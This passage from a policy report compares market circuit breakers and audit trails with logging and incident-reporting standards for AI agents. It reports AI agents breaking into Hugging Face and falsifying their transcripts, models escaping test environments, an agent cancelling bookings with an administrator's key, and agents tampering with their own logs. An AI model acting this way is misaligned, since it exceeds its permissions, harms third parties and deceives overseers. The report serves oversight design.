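| 2010 | The SEC approves pauses for individual stocks five weeks after the flash crash | The SEC proposes the CAT three weeks after the flash crash |
| 2012 | Exchanges adopt the present thresholds | The SEC orders the exchanges to plan the CAT |
| 2016 | | The SEC approves their plan |
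| 2019 | | The exchanges replace their first contractor |
| 2020 | Four market-wide halts | Brokers start reporting in phases |
| 2024 | | The exchanges declare the CAT complete |
| 2026 | | The SEC proposes to take it over |

The difference arose because a halt is much easier to build than a common audit trail. A halt needs one number that everybody can already see, a few thresholds and a way to stop trading, which every exchange had. The audit trail needed thousands of firms, each with its own software, to describe their orders in the same way. The SEC acted equally quickly on both in 2010, so a lack of urgency does not explain the difference.

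The log also costs money every day, whereas a halt costs almost nothing until it happens. Exchanges benefit directly from halting together, because an exchange that stops alone loses customers to competitors. The exchanges and brokers pay for the log, but regulators benefit most from it. AI companies may well have the same incentives. A provider that pauses alone could lose customers, and a shared log would mostly help the authorities and the people it had harmed.

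Errors in a halt rule are also easier to correct. The exchanges started with a crude version in 1988 and changed the thresholds later. By contrast, adding a field to the log may require every firm to rewrite its reporting software, which encourages years of argument about getting it right the first time. The older audit trail for Nasdaq shares suggests a quicker route. It started with one market, and regulators later extended it to other stocks. It remained useful until the CAT was reliable enough to replace it in 2021. AI companies could likewise begin with a log that covers only handovers between them.

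### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Stock exchanges have a regulator that can make them act together. The SEC reviews their rules and could order them to build the CAT. No agency has that power over AI companies, and the proposed shutdown orders would apply to one company at a time. Oversight of finance is also divided. The flash crash spread from futures to shares, which have different regulators, and this division is one reason the CAT does not cover futures.

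Markets also have an accepted public measure of trouble in the S&P 500, and AI has no equivalent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no such measure changed. A provider could count blocked requests or unusual tool use, but it would be measuring its own systems by its own definitions, which it could change to avoid a halt.

Stock market participants are also easier to find than everyone who runs an AI model. Brokers must register, and FINRA can fine or expel them, whereas a halt by all the big AI providers would not affect private copies of open-weight models.

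A general halt would also do more harm in AI than in stock trading. Stock markets close every night, so investors and brokers are used to periods without trading, but a hospital that relies on a model may need it at 3 a.m. Most incidents so far have involved one company's agents, and stopping every provider's models in response would be out of proportion.

The pauses for individual stocks are more useful here. The freight company could announce that its booking service will block for 15 minutes any session that cancels ten of other customers' bookings within an hour. The retailer's agent would then have stopped after ten cancellations, without a phone call. But an attacker who knows the limit can cancel nine bookings an hour until somebody notices, a problem that is less important in share trading. The company could keep the exact number secret, but then an honest retailer would not know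 how to stay within it.

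## Common log formats for AI agents

The common record of US stock orders took 14 years from proposal to completion. AI companies should be able to move faster, because several groups have already drafted formats for recording what an agent does. The most detailed is a draft internet standard that covers a single agent session. OpenTelemetry, which engineers use to monitor software, is better at following work that passes from one company to another. The European Union also requires logs from some AI systems, and standards bodies are still writing the detailed rules. None of these formats is finished, and none seems to let one company ask another to preserve its records.

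### What investigators need from a log

In the earlier example, a retailer's agent used an administrator's key to cancel other customers' freight bookings. An investigator would need to know which agent run did this, which model version it used, whose authority it acted on, and which tools and credentials it used, in what order and with what result. The AI provider, the retailer and the freight company each hold only some of this information.

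Who authorized an action is often the hardest thing to reconstruct from logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. All three companies may have accurate logs of a completed purchase, but the user still can't tell which agent went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

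### The IETF draft on agent conversations

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards and accepts drafts from anyone. It proposes a common format into which software could translate the logs of different companies' agents. A record contains details of the session and a list of entries. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, reasoning or a system event, such as a change of permissions.

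Part of the retailer's record might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "3.0.0-draft",
  "id": "rec-31",
  "session": {
    "session-id": "S-4471",
    "agent-meta": {
      "model-id": "example-model-2",
      "model-provider": "example-provider"
    },
    "entries": [
      {
        "type": "reasoning",
        "content": "Cancelling booking 245 would free a lorry."
      },
      {
        "type": "tool-call",
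        "name": "cancel_booking",
        "input": { "booking": 245 },
        "call-id": "c-2",
        "timestamp": "2026-11-14T21:04:14Z"
      },
      {
        "type": "tool-result",
        "call-id": "c-2",
        "output": "Cancelled"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The shared "call-id" links the cancellation to its result. The result has no timestamp, which the draft allows for every type of entry. Making timestamps optional is an odd choice for a format meant to serve as evidence, and the format has other gaps.

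| What an investigator asks | What the draft provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model acted? | The model's name and provider, both compulsory | A guarantee that the name identifies one exact version |
| On whose authority? | A label for who wrote a piece of code: human, AI, mixed or unknown | The customer, and what the customer allowed |
| With which tool? | The tool's name and input, both compulsory | |
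| With which credential? | No field | A safe way to identify a key without recording it |
| In what order? | The order of the entries | Compulsory times |
| With what result? | The tool's output | A compulsory link between each call and its result |

Companies can add their own fields, so a retailer could record a customer number or a key's fingerprint. But another company's software could not interpret these fields unless the two companies had agreed on what they mean.

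A small mistake in a log format can misdate events by decades. The February version of the draft described numeric timestamps as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another. A program that read seconds as milliseconds would have dated the July attack on Hugging Face to January 1970. Birkholz and colleagues use milliseconds throughout the 31 August version.

The draft is still an individual proposal. In slides for an IETF meeting in Shenzhen, Birkholz and colleagues asked for a working group to take it on. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) made a related request for a session to form a group on auditing agents, which the IETF declined on 6 July. The IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists three other drafts that cite the format, one of which Birkholz co-wrote. The format has labels for the existing logs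 of coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line tool, but that does not mean their makers have adopted it, and there is little public sign that any AI provider uses it.

### What a signature proves

The draft uses COSE, an IETF standard for signing compact data. If anyone changes even one character of a signed record, the signature no longer matches.

As with stop messages, a valid signature shows who signed a record but not whether the contents are true. If the retailer's agent had altered an entry before the program signed it, the signature would still be valid. Birkholz and colleagues' Shenzhen slides blurred this distinction by advertising "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The later slides in IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* correct this: "A signature proves the signer — not the truth of the contents."

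Also, only the signer vouches for the times in a record, and a company that regrets signing one can claim that somebody stole its key. The draft's solution to both problems is to register the signed record with a transparency service, an outside log that can add entries but never change them. The service issues a receipt proving that the record existed by a certain time.

Each signed record also has an unsigned header that gives the session number, the agent's vendor and the start time, so that recipients can sort records without opening them. Somebody could change the session number there without invalidating the signature, so recipients should check the header against the signed contents.

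### A hash chain with three entries

Under the draft, programs sign a record when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. An agent may run for days, as some did in July, and an intruder could rewrite entries before the program signs them. A hash chain makes such tampering easier to detect.

A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of data. In a chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy version could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the booking number, and keep the last three digits.

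| Entry | Action | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancel booking 118 | 0 × 7 + 118 = 118 | 118 |
| 2 | Cancel booking 245 | 118 × 7 + 245 = 1,071 | 071 |
| 3 | Cancel booking 371 | 71 × 7 + 371 = 868 | 868 |

If an intruder changes booking 245 to 246, the hash of entry 2 should be 072, which doesn't match the stored 071. If the intruder corrects the stored hash, the hash of entry 3 should be 875 instead of 868. To hide the change, the intruder has to recalculate every later hash.

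An intruder who controls the whole log can do that, and can also delete entry 3, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The owner therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party, such as a transparency service. If the retailer had sent out 868 at 21:05, a chain that now ended in 875 or 071 would reveal the tampering. The outside party doesn't need to see the entries.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since booking 1245 gives the same hash as booking 245. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

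### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programmers a common way to record what their software does. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation from start to end. Each span has a trace ID, which it shares with the other spans in the same job, and usually the ID of the span that led to it.

OpenTelemetry is adding standard names for AI operations. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover agents. OpenTelemetry also has names for tool calls, document searches and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

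These names still change. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, lists changes in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". During the transition, existing software keeps using the old names by default. Two companies can therefore both use OpenTelemetry and still record the provider under different names. A translation table easily fixes this once somebody notices the mismatch, preferably before an emergency.

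The OpenTelemetry conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had no official release on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), on the website of the AI software company TrueFoundry. Software companies are already writing guides to the conventions, so they are more likely to be widely used than the IETF draft.

OpenTelemetry is a weaker source of evidence, however. Its conventions name fields but do not provide a signature. Engineers also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to show why a website is slow, but it may not include the request that did the damage. It would be sensible to use OpenTelemetry's trace IDs to follow an agent between companies, and the IETF format to preserve and sign each company's part of the record.

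### Joining two halves of a trace

The retailer and the freight company each have half of the agent's trace. If both use the identifiers that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, the agent's request to cancel booking 245 appears in both logs.

| | Retailer's log | Freight company's log |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent asks to cancel booking 245 | Booking service cancels booking 245 |
| Recorded time | 21:04:14.2 | 21:04:12.9 |
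| Trace ID | tr-9 | tr-9 |
| Event ID | r-2 | f-7 |
| Parent ID | r-1 | r-2 |
| Key fingerprint | 5c1e | 5c1e |

The parent ID of event f-7 is r-2, which shows that the agent's request caused the freight company to cancel the booking. The timestamps put the cancellation before the request, so the freight company's clock must be at least 1.3 seconds behind the retailer's. Investigators can correct the freight company's other entries accordingly.

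Without shared identifiers, the companies would have to match events by time. Suppose each clock is accurate to within one second and a request takes up to a second to arrive. The freight company's recorded time could be anywhere from two seconds before the retailer's to three seconds after it, a window of five seconds. If the agent sends a cancellation every four seconds, some entries will have two possible matches. With clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, the window shrinks to 1.2 seconds and each entry has only one match. But if the retailer runs ten such agents at once, even clocks this accurate won't be enough to tell the entries apart. Matching by booking number as well would help, unless several agents try to cancel the same booking.

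For the identifiers to reach both logs, the retailer's software has to send them with each request. An existing web standard, W3C Trace Context, carries the trace number and the number of the previous step. Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend it to include who is acting, on whose behalf and with what permission. The ordinary program that relays the agent's requests should add this information, since the agent might forge it.

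The proposed records of permission would also help establish what the agent was authorized to do. One record would show that the retailer had allowed the agent to make bookings, and another would show any later change. If the freight company's log contains cancellations the agent made with an administrator's key, and no record grants that power, the agent exceeded its authority. This check works only if at least one side keeps honest records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

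Shared identifiers also reveal business information. The freight company could learn roughly how large the retailer's workflow is and which other agents took part in it. One remedy is to give each outside service a different identifier for the same agent, but two victims of that agent could then no longer find each other by comparing identifiers. OpenAI and Hugging Face found each other in a similar way in July, by comparing stolen credentials. A better compromise seems to be encrypting a common identifier so that only an agreed investigator can read it.

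### The EU's logging duty and the ISO/IEC standard

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its duties apply in stages. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Companies must keep these logs for at least six months and give them to authorities on a reasoned request. High-risk uses include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and identifying people by their faces. The logging duty probably wouldn't have covered an agent that books freight, which probably isn't high-risk, or OpenAI's agents in July, which were part of an internal test.

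Two draft standards, one from the IETF and one from ISO/IEC, describe logging in detail. The IETF draft covers recording a whole conversation. The ISO/IEC draft is number 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The table of contents in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, shows that the ISO/IEC draft lists triggers for making a log entry, such as a software error, a possible attack, an unusual input or an intervention by a human supervisor. The draft also sets out what an entry must contain, what it should contain, and who may have access.

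Triggers suit a system that gives one answer at a time, such as software that screens job applications, but they may work less well for agents. Each of the retailer's cancellations was a valid request with a valid key, and may not have looked unusual until there were dozens of them.

The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), builds on the ISO/IEC text and links it to the AI Act. It covers events that could point to a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, events that suggest somebody has substantially modified the system, and events that help a deployer monitor it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard matters because a company that follows a standard of this kind is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

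By June 2026 the ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft, while the European one was open for comment. A catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists June 2027 as the European publication date. It is too early to identify adopters, but the presumption gives companies a strong reason to follow these standards once they are final. The other two formats offer no comparable incentive.

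### Private data, passwords and trade secrets

A complete log of an agent's work may contain medical questions, customer lists, unreleased code and passwords that the agent passed to tools. An intruder who finds such a log does not need to break into the other systems one by one.

Birkholz and colleagues recommend rules that automatically remove passwords and similar items, and suggest that companies delete personal data once the required period ends but keep a hash of it. If the original turns up later, the hash can confirm it is genuine. But short entries are easy to recover from a plain hash. There are only a thousand three-digit booking numbers, for example, so anyone could hash them all and see which matches. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps that number secret.

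Removing private details from a signed record invalidates its signature. The July slides on the IETF format suggest making a separate record for each tool call when a company expects to remove details later. The company could then withhold one sensitive record and hand over the rest with their signatures intact.

### The cost of keeping logs

Storing the evidence of one incident is cheap. The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed would take up less than two gigabytes, even at a generous 100 kilobytes each. Storing them would cost under a dollar a year at typical cloud prices of about two cents per gigabyte per month.

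Nobody knows in advance which session will matter, so a provider would have to keep logs of them all. A provider that handled a billion one-megabyte sessions a day would add a petabyte (a million gigabytes) daily, and after a year it would be paying more than $7 million a month for storage alone. Much of that data would be tool results such as web pages and documents, so providers could save a lot by keeping full results for a few weeks and only their hashes after that.

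However, a few weeks may be too short. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, and the payment card industry's rules require the same. When Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests in late July, it needed records from as early as April. It would have had no evidence of the earliest break-ins with a 30-day limit, like the one on Amazon's cloud service for some Claude models.

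### False entries and doubtful reasoning

An agent that controls its own log can omit or falsify entries. The IETF draft therefore distinguishes the agent from the program that records it, and a recipient can decide how far to trust that program. The recording program, like a stop mechanism, should be beyond the agent's control. The ISO/IEC draft also has a section on monitoring the logging component for anomalies. The best check is another company's record of the same events, because an agent would have to break into both companies' systems to make false records match.

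Even an accurate log can be dangerous to read, because Birkholz and colleagues warn that a malicious prompt in a record may take effect when another AI system processes it. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse its attack logs, and other victims will want to do the same. The model that reads the logs should therefore have no access to anything an attacker could use.

Reasoning is the least dependable part of a trace. Some providers encrypt it, and the IETF draft has a field for the encrypted text, which investigators can read only with the provider's help. Even readable reasoning may differ from the process that produced the agent's actions. It is still worth keeping because it can suggest where to look. An investigator who reads "Cancelling booking 245 would free a lorry" knows to check what happened to the lorry, but has to use the tool calls and the freight company's records to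 establish what the agent did.

### Preserving and handing over logs

None of these formats seems to cover preservation orders, which are instructions to stop deleting certain records. The IETF draft has no such message, and OpenTelemetry's conventions only name fields. The tables of contents of the ISO/IEC and European drafts list storage and third-party access, but not preservation orders.

Existing proposals cover the handover of logs only slightly better. Birkholz and colleagues require companies to log who looked at which records, when and on what legal basis, and what they disclosed. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a common way for auditors to search logs by session, agent, tool or time, but only as possible future work.

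A preservation message would be fairly easy to agree on, because it doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. The duty officer who hesitated to stop the retailer's agent could have preserved its records with much less risk to the customer. The message would need to identify the records by trace ID, key fingerprint or period, and give a date after which normal deletion resumes. In its reply, the company should list what it has kept and what it had already deleted.

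Handing over the contents takes longer, since lawyers may need to review them and somebody may need to remove private data. The IETF draft already lets a company send a signature separately from the record it covers. The provider could send the signature on Saturday night and the record a week later, and the freight company could then verify that nobody had changed the record in between.

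## Incident report forms and legal deadlines

Other companies and the authorities won't ask for an agent's logs until they hear that something has gone wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and researchers working with several AI companies have each produced a general form for reporting incidents. Governments have passed or proposed laws that require AI developers to report incidents, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The laws define incidents differently, and the reports go to authorities, not to the other companies involved.

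### The OECD framework

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose 29 questions for incident reports. They started with 88 questions from four existing systems, including an AI incident database and a product recall portal. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 they considered necessary.

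The seven compulsory questions cover the title, a description, the AI system's part in the incident, the person reporting it, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the system's name and version are optional. This helps members of the public who don't know what software harmed them. But a company checking whether a report describes its own incident would look first at the date and the system's name.

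Reporters who do know which system was involved type its name into a free text box. One person might write "Claude" and another "Fable 5", and software would have trouble telling that they mean the same model.

The five severity levels are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. The scale therefore mixes how severe the harm is with whether it occurred. A near miss that could have killed a thousand people is at most a "serious hazard", which a hurried official might rank below an "incident" that damaged one car. The form also lets reporters tick more than one level, which looks like an oversight.

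Most questions have a fixed set of answers, so software can compare responses across countries, but the framework does not specify a file format. It invites authorities to make more questions compulsory, and any authority that adopts it should start by requiring the date and the system's name.

### FLARE-AI

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One of OpenAI's forms has four required fields, while the US cybersecurity agency's has up to 20. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in several of these forms, because there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

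With FLARE-AI, a reporter can send one completed form to many recipients. The first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether somebody with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory.

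The result is a file that software can read. Part of a report on the retailer's agent that cancelled other customers' freight bookings might look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
  "schema:dateCreated": "2026-11-14T22:10:00Z",
  "flare:aiSystem": [
    {
      "@type": "schema:SoftwareApplication",
      "name": "example-provider",
      "version": "example-model-2"
    }
  ],
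  "flare:severity": "high"
}
```

Software uses the prefixes "schema" and "flare" to identify which vocabulary defines each field. The date is when somebody created the report, which may be well after the incident. Two companies could easily disagree about what "high" means.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, in addition to the model's name, they need the version, the location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. FLARE-AI has an optional field for session numbers, which would let a provider find the right logs directly.

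| | OECD framework | FLARE-AI | California's legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 29, seven compulsory | 17 to 30, six compulsory | Four |
| AI system | Optional free text | Compulsory | Not listed |
| Date | Optional, for the first known occurrence | Compulsory timestamp | Compulsory, for the incident |
| Severity | Compulsory, five levels | Not among the compulsory fields | The reasons the incident qualifies |
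| Type of harm | Compulsory, seven types | Compulsory | Not listed |
| Session number | Not listed | Optional | Not listed |
| File format | None specified | JSON and JSON-LD | None specified |

When a reporter names a model, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer to the report's recipients. But the freight company's engineer doesn't know which model is cancelling her bookings, and Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it in July. They could still select every large AI developer by hand, which would have been an improvement on what Hugging Face had.

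FLARE-AI sends some reports by email, so someone has to monitor the mailbox at night and on weekends. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions on real flaws and fixed the problems this revealed, but they have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They describe it as a coordination tool that does not prepare submissions for particular regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report would have to file its report separately.

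### Reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

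Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
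- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce such behaviour do not count.

Only the fourth test can apply before harm has occurred. The July breach would not have met the first three, because there is no sign that it injured anyone or did damage on that scale. But the agents falsified parts of their transcripts, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had to consider the fourth.

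A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

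### The EU's two reporting duties

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The deadline is 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death, and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that many of them have signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

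Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so a near miss does not qualify.

### Bills in Congress

Nathaniel Moran, who also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June. The bill would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a wide range of events, most of which need not involve harm. These include a model trying to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have. Developers would also have to report certain dangerous model abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

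Moran's bill also covers near misses that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety and that the developer's own safeguards did not prevent. For example, if an outsider stopped a model from shutting down a power station, the developer would have to report it. This is a good rule, because a developer that escaped disaster by luck has a lot to learn from the incident but little reason to publicise it.

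Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that the bill sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal. The bill uses California's four incident categories but, unlike California, counts theft of model weights or a loss of control even if no one is hurt.

The bill would also make large developers give the government the names and contact details of three people, which is close to the emergency contact list AI companies lack. However, the list the government publishes would omit the contact details, so Hugging Face could not have used it in July. The bill would require companies to publish summaries of their models in a machine-readable format, but it leaves the format of incident reports to later regulations.

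A Senate bill of July 2026, which AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises, would also improve the tracking of AI incidents.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident, usually with injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent cases | Four items |
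| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State government | Short statement |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National authority | European Commission template |
| EU, most capable models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Items listed in the code |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident, often without harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Commerce Department; police for urgent cases | Date, reasons, internal use, and anything regulators add |
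| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous behaviour, abilities or near misses | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Commerce Department | Description, discovery date, causes, security implications |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Four kinds of event outside testing | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Not specified |

### How many reports one incident produces

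Suppose the retailer's agent cancels its 600 bookings early in 2027, and Congress has passed all three bills by then. This is unlikely, but it shows how the bills would overlap. One of the cancelled lorries was carrying supplies to a dialysis clinic in Rotterdam, and a patient needs emergency treatment as a result. The provider hears about the patient at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February. Its model is large enough for all these laws to cover it.

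| Rule or form | If the bookings are the only loss | Once a patient is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, if this is a "loss of control" |
| EU, high-risk systems | No, since freight booking probably isn't high-risk | No, for the same reason |
| EU, most capable models | Probably not | Yes, if the harm is "serious" |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if this is a "loss of control" | The same |
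| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, since the agent used an administrator's key without permission | The same |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, since nobody intended the agent's goal | The same |
| OECD framework | "Incident", for economic harm | "Incident" or "serious incident" |
| FLARE-AI | Accepts a report | Accepts a report |

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control", so the provider could argue that it never lost control, since it could have stopped the model at any time. But the retailer plainly did lose control of its agent. SB 53 refers elsewhere to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", which suggests that the retailer's loss would count. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss-of-control scenario by the model's goals, so under that bill one can occur even while the developer can still switch the model off.

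A cautious provider would report wherever a definition might apply. If New York's definition covers the case, its calendar would look like this:

| Due by | Report |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February | Police, if other patients are still in danger |
| Thursday 4 February | New York; Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act |
| Monday 8 February | Commerce Department again, under the AI Incident Reporting Act |
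| Tuesday 16 February | California; Homeland Security; European AI Office |

That makes seven first reports, and Illinois could add an eighth. The Commerce Department would receive two about the same event, four days apart and with different contents. Corrections and follow-up reports would add to the total.

None of the seven reports goes to the freight company, which could block the agent, or to the clinic. The laws also rely on the provider finding out about the patient. But the provider's logs contain only cancelled bookings, and the clinic, which knows about the patient, has probably never heard of the provider.

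### Patterns that no single company can see

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call "detection asymmetry". Developers see most dangerous behaviour first but have the least incentive to report it, while others see the harm without knowing its cause. The study, from the non-profit Arcadia Impact, tests whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they should, and assesses laws as they stood in April 2026.

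Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria and arranged them as a flowchart. The first is whether AI was a cause, and later ones include severity, spread across borders and near misses. The possible outcomes are international escalation, a lesser alert or no action. They applied the flowchart to ten cases, recording where each triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. Five cases led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

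The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but were harder to apply to harm that builds up. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Thousands of such images should clearly reach a legal threshold, even if a single image might not. The flowchart therefore groups incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period, as EU rules already require banks to do for related computer failures.

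This kind of trigger often needs data from several developers. Last summer, the same fault in the testing firm Irregular's environments led to break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, but each developer could see only its own case. A regulator with both reports could have connected them only if the reports named Irregular. The four items California requires in a report do not include contractors.

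Gomez and colleagues think developers could share such data if they removed identifying details. Even the shared data would miss some patterns. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign in the study, and the AI companies' own data would not have revealed it.

The authors tested their criteria on ten cases they had chosen, and acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of them differently. Ten cases are enough to show that reporting rules have gaps, but not how often the rules fail. The clearest gaps are in the laws themselves. California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is easy to apply but very high, while the EU's threshold of "serious harm" to health is lower but hard for a developer to measure.

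The EU's rules for banks are a better model. Their thresholds include disruption to more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. A provider could check most of these figures on the first day.

### One format for many authorities

Banks had the same problem of overlapping reports before AI companies did. One failed computer system can affect a bank's customers in a dozen countries. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE defines a common set of fields for operational failures, including cyberattacks, in a form that software can read. A bank can use the same fields for its first report, updates and final report.

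FIRE does not require authorities to agree on when a bank must report or how quickly. Each can adopt all, part or none of the format, so FIRE is easy to accept and to ignore. British regulators took FIRE into account when they proposed their own incident reporting rules, but there is little public sign that authorities elsewhere have replaced their forms with it. The EU has a separate template for banks.

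AI regulators could copy FIRE's approach without waiting for their governments to agree on definitions. In the freight example, the provider would record the date, the model version, the session number and the harm so far in one file, and each authority would take the fields it needs. The provider would still have several deadlines, but it would not have to describe the same event seven times and risk contradicting itself.

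California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports developers send to the federal government. If both provisions took effect, one report could satisfy the federal government and California, and reach any other state that opted in.

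The authorities would also need to pass on what they learn. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the steps after a report as a basic part of the design. California will publish only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. If a testing firm's error affects five developers and one reports it, the other four need to hear about it sooner than an annual summary would allow.

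### Early reports and accurate reports

A short deadline makes people report before they know what happened, but with a long one the report may come too late to help anyone. The July breach shows how much the choice can matter. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after finding that someone or something had gained administrator access to a server in its test environment. If a reporting deadline had started that day, it would have started before OpenAI knew who or what had gained access.

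| Deadline | Report due | Situation on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 8 July | Three days before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 7 days | 12 July | The break-in was under way |
| 15 days | 20 July | OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible |

Only the shortest deadline would have fallen before the break-in. Even then, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report only if OpenAI had recognised a loss of control. The report would have gone to the Commerce Department. Because nobody yet knew that Hugging Face was a target, a warning would have helped only if the department had quickly passed it on to companies that host AI models and code.

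Early reports can also mislead. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it suggested two explanations for the model behind it, both wrong. An official who acted on either could have spent days investigating the wrong companies. Writing reports also takes time from the people trying to stop the incident. A low reporting threshold with a short deadline could leave an agency with more alerts than it can read.

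But waiting 15 days does not guarantee accuracy. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after discovering that its agents were responsible. A 15-day deadline is too long for a warning and too short for a full investigation, so it makes more sense to require a brief notice within a day or two and a full account later.

Moran's bill comes closest to this. The first report need only include what the developer knows at the time, but the developer must add to it as more information emerges. California allows but does not require developers to amend their reports, so a mistaken first version could stand indefinitely.

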